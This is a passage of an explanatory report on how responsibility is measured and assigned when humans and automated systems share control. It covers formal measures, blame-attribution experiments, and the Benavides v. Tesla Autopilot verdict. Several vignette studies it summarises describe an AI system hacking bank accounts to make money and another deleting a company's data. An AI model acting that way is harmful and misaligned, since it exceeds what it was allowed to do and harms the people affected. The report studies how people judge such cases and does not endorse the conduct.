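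In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two strong systems that differed only in their thresholds. One flagged 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones. About 79% of all items got a red light, and only half of those were defective. The model predicts that the operator's share is 73% with this system and 12% with the other, whose threshold suited the students' task. A deployer could therefore raise an operator's share by making the alert less informative.

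### A degree of responsibility for one event

An accident inquiry needs a measure for a single decision rather than ResQu's average over many. For this, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts from a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. Some variables are set from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. To work out what would have happened if something had been different, an analyst fixes one variable at a new value and recalculates the others.

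Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give a model of a car that a driver and a driving assistant control together. In words, its main equations are:

- the driver brakes if there is an obstacle and the driver is paying attention;
- the assistant brakes if the driver brakes or the sensor detects an obstacle;
- a collision occurs if there is an obstacle and neither of them brakes.

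Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is:

degree = 1 / (N + 1)

A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's action alone. A party that was not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

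Suppose the driver is attentive, the car's sensor works, and both the driver and the assistant brake. Either could have kept going without causing a collision, because the other would still have braked. Each would become decisive after one change, the other not braking, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for avoiding the collision. If the driver is distracted and only the assistant brakes, the assistant's degree is 1 and the driver's is 0.

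Now suppose the driver is distracted and the sensor fails, so neither party brakes and the car crashes. If either had braked, there would have been no crash, so each has a degree of 1. Because the degrees add up to 2, they are not shares of a whole. A jury that must divide fault into percentages, as in the *Benavides* case discussed later, could not use them directly.

The result also depends on how the analyst builds the model. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model leaves out the timing, both throws are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model includes the timing, only Suzy's throw is a cause, and her degree is 1 if the analyst may suppose that Billy's accurate throw would have missed, and 1/2 otherwise.

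Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what they knew before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0. Each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, an operator who acts on an alert, believing that such alerts are false 5% of the time, has a blame of 0.05 if a false alert leads to harm. A lawyer could argue that the operator should have known the true rate was 40%, which would raise the blame to 0.4.

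These definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, so they do not settle moral responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the underlying definition of a cause with the legal form of the necessary-element test that Porter and colleagues use. A later section covers how people judge responsibility, but *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites an experiment in which the degree of responsibility predicted judgements of group members better than a simple counterfactual test did.

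### Narrowing another party's options

A party can also shape an outcome by leaving others with less room to act. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure this for people, robots and vehicles that share a space. They count as feasible every acceleration, in any direction, that would not lead to a collision within a short period. The effect of one party on another is then:

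reduction = (other's options after the expected move − other's options after the actual move) / (other's options after the expected move)

The expected move is what the first party should normally have done, such as continuing at the same speed. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the first party took options away and negative if it created some.

In one simulated case, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path. This removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot more room, and scores −0.1. Slowing down does not always lower the score, however. When two paths cross, a vehicle that brakes may block the way and score 0.1, while one that accelerates may clear it sooner and score −0.2.

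The method also works for near misses, in which nobody is hurt. It fails when two parties independently cause the same harm. If two vehicles close in on a third from both sides and leave it no escape, each scores 0 because the other would have trapped it anyway. George and colleagues recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases. The choice of expected move can also change a score from positive to negative, and they call designing acceptable expected moves an open challenge. They tested the method on constructed scenarios, without human participants.

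### Three answers about one collision

In a hypothetical accident, a shuttle bus is driven by software that sounds an alert when it classifies something ahead as an obstacle. An operator on board can brake at any time. Over many past encounters, the alert sounded half the time, and in 99% of cases the operator braked when it sounded and held off when it didn't.

One day the software misclassifies a crouching pedestrian as a shadow and gives no alert. It is also driving the bus at 8 m/s when it should be driving at 4 m/s. The operator does not brake, and the bus hits the pedestrian. After allowing for reaction time, the operator had 8 metres to stop the bus, which can brake at up to 5 m/s².

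The ResQu share is calculated directly from the records. When the operator agrees with the alert 99% of the time, the operator's share is 0.08, and the alert accounts for the remaining 0.92 of the uncertainty.

On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the operator's failure to brake has a degree of responsibility of 1, since hard braking would have prevented the collision. The software's silence also has a degree of 1 if an alert would have made the operator brake hard. The excess speed has a degree of 1/2. Without braking, the bus would have hit the pedestrian even at 4 m/s, but with gentle braking, at 2 m/s², it would have avoided the pedestrian at 4 m/s and not at its actual speed.

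George and colleagues designed their method for separate bodies, such as the bus and the pedestrian, so comparing two controllers of one bus requires adapting it. Stopping within 8 metres takes at least 1 m/s² of braking from the proper speed and at least 4 m/s² from the actual speed. The range of braking that would have worked therefore shrank from 4 m/s² wide to 1 m/s² wide, a reduction of (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. If operators are expected to leave the brake alone unless the alert sounds, the operator did what was expected and scores 0.

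| Measure | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu share | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1 | 1 for the silence, 1/2 for the speed |
| Reduction of the other's options | 0 | 0.75 |

The measures give the operator scores ranging from 0 to 1 because each uses a different baseline. ResQu compares the operator's decisions across all the encounters with what anyone would have predicted from the alert. Chockler and Halpern compare this collision with what would have happened if one party had acted differently. The reduction-of-options measure compares each party's conduct with what others were entitled to expect. If the deployer's rules had required operators to brake for anyone they could see, the operator's score on this last measure would probably rise above 0, because braking would have given the software more ways to avoid the pedestrian.

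ResQu is suited to designing a system. A deployer can use it to check in advance whether an operator's decisions will vary independently of the alert, provided the deployer also checks how accurate those decisions are. The same number would mislead a court, because the operator's share would be 0.08 both on the day of the collision and on a day when they spotted someone the software had missed and braked in time. Douer and Meyer object that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is retrospective and assumes a known set of actions. Those are drawbacks for a designer, but an investigator works after the event and often has a log of the actions. George and colleagues intend their measure for both purposes, and show how a robot could use it to choose its next move.

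### Shares that add up

Another approach produces shares that add up to a fixed total, even when chance plays a part. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If car A brakes, it still has a 20% chance of sliding into the junction, while car B has a 60% chance if it brakes. Neither brakes, and they crash.

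Mu and Najib divide responsibility by the Shapley value, a standard method of sharing out a joint result. It adds the parties' choices one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each choice raises the chance of harm. Until a party's choice has been added, the calculation assumes that this party does its best to prevent the harm. Had both cars braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The shares are:

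car A: [(0.6 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.2)] / 2 = 0.64

car B: [(0.2 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.6)] / 2 = 0.24

Car A has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares total 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Mu and Najib proved that the shares always add up to this avoidable risk, that parties who make identical contributions get equal shares, and that a party whose choice makes no difference gets none. If both cars brake and slide into each other anyway, both shares are 0.

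The method is generous about how everyone else would behave. Car A's share depends partly on the assumption that car B would have braked if given the chance, which may be untrue of the real car B. The method also gives a larger share to whoever had more power to prevent the harm, so an operator of a jointly controlled machine who had half a second to react would tend to get a small share.

### Outcomes for which nobody answers

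Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, set a stricter condition for saying that a party could have done otherwise. They hold a party responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. A decision procedure has a responsibility gap if it can end in an outcome for which no party meets this condition.

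Researchers have proved that a procedure with two possible results, yes and no, is free of responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every course the process can take includes a point at which one party could have guaranteed either result. For example, a dean may decide a matter alone or pass it to a committee of three that votes by majority. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have decided either way and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. The theorem does not hold if there is a third possible result, such as "maybe".

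The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far. When they do not, Naumov and Tao count a party as responsible only if it also knew how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the short straw could have picked the long one but had no way to tell which it was, and so is not responsible. Under this condition, a dictator who knows how to bring about either result is still enough to avoid a gap, but is no longer necessary.

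*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a prisoner who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the state governor agree. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, nobody is responsible, because neither party could have guaranteed clemency without the other's agreement. Letting the board decide first does not help, since the governor cannot overrule a refusal.

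Other definitions give a different answer in the same case. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the board and the governor a degree of 1/2 each, because each refusal would have been decisive after one change, the other's agreement. Mu and Najib's method also gives each a share of 1/2. Kerkhove and colleagues proved that a group's actions are a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model specifies. By this result, the board's refusal is a cause by itself if the governor would have agreed. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes that the other party might have done anything at all, would have done its best, or would have done what it was actually going to do.

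The same pattern can arise when a robot acts only if its software proposes an action and an operator approves it. Either party can block a harmful action, so both are responsible if the robot takes one. But if the software never proposes a necessary action, nobody is responsible for the omission, because the operator could not order the action and the software could not guarantee approval. A deployer can close this gap by letting the operator start the action without a proposal.

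Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for such gaps is computationally hard even when each party acts only once and in a fixed order, so designers cannot count on a fast method that works for every large procedure. Checking that exactly one party is responsible for each harm is easier than checking that at least one is, but still hard.

Even a procedure without gaps can place responsibility on someone who had no reason to act differently. The shuttle bus operator knew that braking hard at any moment would guarantee no collision. Naumov and Tao's definition therefore makes the operator responsible for hitting the pedestrian, even though the alert was silent and the operator's ResQu share was only 0.08. The definition requires the person to know a way to prevent the harm, but not to have any sign that it is coming.

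## Whom people blame when a human and a machine share the driving

Jurors and newspaper readers assign blame without calculating degrees of responsibility. Their judgements matter because juries in the United States often decide who pays after a crash, and public anger can push lawmakers to regulate. Psychologists study these judgements with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating the people and machines in them.

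*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three vignette studies of shared driving, and the journal version (2020) adds two more. In most of the vignettes, a primary driver drives the car, and a secondary driver monitors the primary driver and can override it. Either driver can be a human or a machine.

In one story, Hank is driving on a two-lane mountain road when he sees a man walking ahead in his lane. The brakes fail. Hank could move into the empty lane beside him but does not. The car's software could override him and change lanes, but it doesn't either, and the car kills the man. The researchers call this a "missed intervention", in which both the primary driver (here, Hank) and the secondary driver (the software) err. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver stays in an empty lane, but the secondary driver overrides him and steers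 into a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver errs.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The two kinds of rating were so similar that the researchers combined them. The first study had 786 US participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their average ratings were:

| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Only the secondary driver erred | Both erred |
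|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Human 19, machine 84 | Human 78, machine 53 |
| Machine | Human | Machine 16, human 87 | Machine 57, human 73 |
| Human | Human | Primary 21, secondary 84 | Primary 74, secondary 74 |
| Machine | Machine | Primary 22, secondary 81 | Primary 68, secondary 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine, but they blamed the machine less when both made mistakes.

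The bottom two rows help explain the difference. Participants rated a machine's blame at 68 or 69 when it erred alongside another machine, but at only 53 or 57 when it erred alongside a human. The human's blame rating hardly depended on the partner. Participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of the software don't explain why the machine's blame fell.

### A gap that shrinks in a representative sample

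The gap between human and machine was about 17 points in each of the first two studies. In the third, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the preprint reported no reliable gap. For the journal version, the researchers used a simpler statistical model, left out the participants who had rated the car's programmer, and reported a gap of 3.6 points.

The fourth and fifth studies showed different groups of people the same realistic newspaper article about a missed intervention. The 375 Mechanical Turk participants blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine. Among 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was only 2.6 points, with the human at about 69 and the machine at about 67. Given the standard errors (2.2 and 0.9 points), chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Mechanical Turk participants therefore seem to be a poor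 guide to how strongly the general public feels about this question, although both groups blamed the human more.

### Studies in which the machine gets more blame

Other experiments appear to show the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, on cars that had only one driver. People blamed a machine slightly more than a human for the same mistake. Participants expected machines to make more mistakes, so high expectations do not explain the extra blame. The researchers think people may hold machines to a higher standard before letting them drive. However, in the second study by Awad and colleagues, a human and a machine that each drove alone and failed to swerve both scored 76, so it is not clear that people generally blame a lone machine more.

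Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the AI 47 and the user 87.

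The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants now judged the human to be the more important cause. They saw a human as more of a cause than an AI even when both had made the same decision or performed the same action.

These findings conflict less with those on shared driving than they first appear to. In the basic hacking story, only the AI did anything wrong, as when a machine intervenes badly in shared driving. Franklin and colleagues' machines had no human partner to share the blame. People blame the human more than the machine mainly when both have erred, and another set of experiments found the same pattern when nobody knew which one had erred.

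### When the teammate is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with a teammate, which was either an AI system or another person. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not say which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. A score of 100 put all of it on the person whose teammate varied, and 50 split it equally.

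| Study | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

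The effect size, d, is the difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People took more responsibility themselves when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human, although the story gave them no reason to think the mistake was theirs. In the first study, they still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. They propose that people see an AI system as bound by its instructions and assigned role, and therefore treat the human as the one who had a real choice. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI teammate raised the human's share of the responsibility. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have justified their earlier answers by rating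 the human as freer. The researchers found no support for two other explanations they tested, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people think an AI lacks a mind.

Carro and Lagnado's second experiment is better evidence for the role of autonomy, because they varied it directly. When the AI chose how to make the money, most of the blame moved from the user to the AI. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. If people come to see software agents as free to choose their own methods, they may place less extra responsibility on human teammates.

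### Judging the human by the alternatives

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied how people judge responsibility when control can pass between a human and an AI. Their 50 participants watched a car cross a grid of streets towards the driver's workplace. The human knew about road closures, and the AI knew which traffic spots were congested. Neither knew about accidents in advance. At one point in each trip, the AI asked the human whether to switch control. Whoever then had control drove the rest of the way.

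The car arrived late in all 16 commutes, and participants rated how responsible the human and the AI each were for this, from 0 to 100. The commutes formed eight pairs. Within a pair, the human made the same decision and the car took the same route, but a traffic spot elsewhere was congested in one version and clear in the other. The opposite decision would therefore have got the car there on time in only one version.

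The researchers proposed this formula for the human's responsibility:

responsibility = b₀ + b₁E + b₂S + b₃(E × S)

E is how strongly one would have expected the human to make the other decision, given what the human knew. S is the probability that the other decision would have succeeded, given how the roads actually were. The four weights, b₀ to b₃, come from fitting the formula to participants' ratings.

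Suppose the human believes the chance of arriving on time is 80% if they drive and 50% if the AI does. With the researchers' settings, a person with those beliefs would choose to drive about 92% of the time, so E is 0.92 if the human lets the AI drive instead. If the beliefs were reversed, E would be 0.08. In both cases, S depends on facts the human may not have known, such as whether the other route was congested.

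The formula's predictions for the human had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings across the 16 commutes, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model based on how long the human had driven. For the AI, time spent driving predicted the ratings better (0.96) than a model based on whether the trip would have succeeded without the AI (0.64). However, ratings of the AI varied little from one commute to another, so there was less for either model to explain.

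The paired commutes test more directly whether people care what would have happened otherwise, and they provide only weak evidence that people do. Participants rated the human 6.5 points more responsible on average when the other decision would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero. S alone predicted ratings of the human worse than any other model tested, while E alone did nearly as well as the full formula. Participants therefore seem to have judged the human mainly on whether the decision was sensible, and much less on whether the other decision would have turned out better. Individuals also differed widely. The simple driving-time model best described 21 of the 50 participants, and the full formula only three.

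Participants held the human more responsible than the AI overall. This may be because only the human could decide who would drive, rather than because of a general attitude to machines. An experiment in which the AI could also refuse or take control would help to separate the effect of being human from the effect of deciding who drives. In real cars, the human usually has that decision too, since manufacturers tend to let the driver override the system.

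### Drivers who could not have taken over in time

The power to override is of little use without time to act. In Awad and colleagues' stories, readers learn that Hank sees the pedestrian or can override the software, and that he decides not to intervene. Someone who has supervised an automated car for an hour may not notice the pedestrian in time to make that decision.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was paying full attention, was distracted by the car's entertainment system for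 a short or long time, or was mind-wandering a little or a lot.

Participants recognised that distraction made drivers less aware of their surroundings and less able to avoid the crash. But those who rated the driver as less able did not assign the driver less responsibility, or the car and manufacturer more. The study estimated that the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's. Distracted drivers were rated roughly 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, with no significant difference between those who had been reading the news and those who had been daydreaming.

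One could defend these judgements by saying that a driver who reads the news is responsible for becoming unable to respond. That defence is weaker for a driver whose mind wanders, because Beckers and colleagues point out that this is a common effect of supervising automation for a long time. Participants may also have been thinking of the driver's official duties, since the researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A high rating could therefore mean "it was the driver's job to watch the road" rather than "the driver deserves blame".

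Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who might one day work in self-driving ambulances. They asked who would be most responsible if an ambulance crashed while driving itself, with nobody on board required to touch the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For emergency driving, the figures were 19, nine and six.

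Unlike the online participants, these respondents have a professional stake in the answer, but they too were judging a hypothetical situation. Only one of them had ever used a highly automated driving service. The survey shows what they expect to be held responsible for, not how they would see their own part after a real crash. The users of Javdani and colleagues' feeding arm, who did not blame the software for its errors under shared control, were judging failures they had experienced. Expectations still matter, because they can affect whether people use automated driving. One respondent would not use it at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

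### Whether juries would let manufacturers off

Awad and colleagues argue from their results that if people blame the machine less when both drivers err, juries will tend to absolve manufacturers in such cases, leaving them too little reason to make their cars safer. They therefore suggest that national safety rules may be needed. They compare this to the period before the 1960s, when US carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants because people attributed crashes to drivers. Regulation then required cars that protect occupants in a crash. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, was a little more cautious in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, where he said that "the public and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology.

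"Absolve" is too strong a word for these results. If a jury divided fault in proportion to the average ratings in the first study, the machine's share would be 53 / (53 + 78), or about 40%, when the human was the primary driver, and 57 / (57 + 73), or about 44%, when the machine was. In the representative sample, it would be about 49%. A manufacturer that had to pay 40% or more of the damages for every such death would still have a strong reason to improve its cars. The jury in the *Benavides* case, which the next section covers, assigned Tesla a smaller share, 33%, and the driver 67%, but a single verdict depends on the evidence in that case.

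Shares calculated from the ratings are also only a rough guide to what a jury would decide, because participants did not have to judge whether the car was defective or whether a company had taken reasonable care. They heard no experts, received no instructions from a judge and did not deliberate. The stories also left no doubt about facts that real parties dispute, such as whether the software was engaged in the Katy crash. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that emotional details and media coverage may change how people respond to a real crash.

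Some evidence suggests that people treat companies more harshly. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people thought victims deserved more compensation when automation caused a crash than when a human caused an equally severe one. If a jury gives the manufacturer a smaller share of a larger award, the manufacturer could still pay just as much.

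In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave participants a task closer to a juror's. They trained 199 online participants in basic tests of legal fault, then presented a harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a company's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

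About 36% of participants had given the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer were responsible for everything its system did, its share would have risen by the AI's 15% to 55%. Instead, this participant reduced the deployer's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

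When the AI was removed as a party to blame, the victim or user picked up some of its share in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed it. Much of this was arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage even if their relative shares stay the same. After allowing for that, the victim or user still took on more blame 27% of the time. This supports part of Awad and colleagues' worry, because blame for a machine does not automatically pass to the company behind it. But most participants never blamed the AI, and none of the cases they judged involved driving.

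The same experiment also gives some reason to doubt that jurors would ignore a driver's inability to act. Participants answered separate questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the other two features, duty and ability, received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. The figure would have been 58% if the shares of fault had been randomly rearranged. Beckers and colleagues found no such effect of ability on its own. Their participants did not have to consider duty and ability separately before assigning responsibility, but a lawyer can make jurors do so.

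Lawyers also influence which parties a jury considers. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI hardly changed. Naming the manufacturer in a lawsuit may therefore reduce the driver's share of the blame, even if jurors think no worse of the software.

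## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla. McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot, an older and simpler driver-assistance system than FSD, when he ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The judgment requires Tesla to pay about $243 million. According to Insurance Journal, the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

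### The last 66 seconds

Autopilot's two main functions were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, like FSD (Supervised), so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial, describes the crash in detail. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home. Cruise control limited the car to 45 mph off highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62 mph. This overrode the limit but left Autopilot on,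 because the system stays engaged when a driver presses the pedal lightly, and McGee never pressed it more than 20% of the way. McGee set the speed while the software steered, an arrangement that Hagenow and colleagues would call divisible shared control.

The distances and times in the middle three rows of this table are based on a car traveling at 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second.

| Time before impact | Distance away | Event |
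|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | Unknown | A dashboard alert warned that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it |
| 11 seconds | 1,000 feet | The intersection was in clear view from at least this far away |
| 5.8 seconds | 525 feet | The parked car came within the stated range of the collision-warning system |
| 1.65 seconds | 150 feet | Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and gave no cause |
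| 0 | 0 | The Tesla hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Benavides and Angulo |

As he approached the intersection, McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of any of them and never applied the emergency brakes, although both systems could operate at up to 90 mph. The sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

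An attentive driver at that speed needs roughly 320 feet to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and hard braking at 7 m/s². McGee could have seen the intersection from three times that distance. A loud warning at 525 feet might also have saved Benavides, if McGee had looked up at once and braked. The visual alert at 1.65 seconds came too late to help, and the order's footnotes conflict on whether McGee received it.

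### Which claims reached the jury

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. They had also sued McGee, but Fortune (2025) reports that they settled that case separately, so he was not a defendant at the trial.

Bloom dismissed the last two claims. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, explains that the plaintiffs had no evidence that this car differed from Tesla's intended design, and that Tesla owed them no duty that could support a misrepresentation claim. The design and warning claims went to trial, along with a request for punitive damages.

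Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under either test, jurors must consider what was technically possible when the company made the product, so this jury had to judge the car by the standards of 2019.

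Tesla asked Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused, finding enough evidence for a jury to decide that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025). McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

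### The plaintiffs' case

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let McGee use Autopilot on Card Sound Road. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After an investigation that began in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent the recommendation to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond. Tesla says that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later rejected the NTSB's recommendations.

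The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to make drivers pay attention. Autopilot checked for hands on the steering wheel and locked drivers out after repeated warnings. McGee had triggered 23 lockouts in the three months he had owned the car. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have locked him out again. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

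This is the strongest part of the plaintiffs' case, because the warning signs concerned the same driver and car that later crashed. Tesla had records of this misuse, even if a company can fairly say that it cannot foresee every misuse. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot by the day of the crash. She also conceded that nobody could know whether he would have been using his phone without Autopilot.

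The evidence about marketing was less closely tied to the crash. In 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car's radar should detect anything large or dense ahead and start braking, even an "alien spaceship". A Tesla video had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the Tesla video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. He did say he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands, and he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

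Cummings argued that McGee had grown complacent because he thought the car would make up for his lapses. She had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's on-screen messages confused users, but in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

### Tesla's case

McGee's statements were Tesla's best evidence. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down and had dropped his phone. He later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs and that the car would not stop at them by itself. He also said nothing had prevented him from acting to avoid the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that McGee had driven this road dozens of times and always had to brake for the stop sign himself.

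Tesla then argued that the features the plaintiffs wanted were rare or unavailable in 2019. More than 70 car models had driver-assistance systems, but only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing, which limits a system to approved roads. Cadillac had designed its system for hands-free driving, whereas Tesla required drivers to hold the wheel. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla said that if lacking these features made the Model S defective, almost every comparable car on the market was defective too.

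The rarity of these features is only a partial defence. The Cadillac and the four cars with cameras show that both were feasible in 2019, and a whole industry can adopt a design that is less safe than it reasonably could be. Tesla argued that geofencing suited its car less well because its system followed lane markings through cameras instead of relying on detailed maps, and because restricting it to certain roads would deny drivers a safety aid elsewhere. But that does not explain why Tesla told drivers in its own manual not to use Autosteer on roads like this one.

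Tesla's argument about emergency braking is more persuasive. In 2019, emergency braking systems responded to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but the Tahoe was off the road and side-on to the Tesla. A car that braked for everything near its path would sometimes brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. Tesla said that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash at McGee's speed. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

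Tesla also argued that the car should not have stopped while its driver "was telling it to 'go'". This is a good reason for software not to brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, just as a copilot should be slow to override a pilot's command. It is a weaker reason for not sounding a warning, which would have left McGee in full control. He may have been pressing the pedal only because he did not know what lay ahead. Tesla argued that, under NHTSA's tests at the time, manufacturers were not supposed to alert drivers to vehicles outside their lane, and that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

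### How 33% became $243 million

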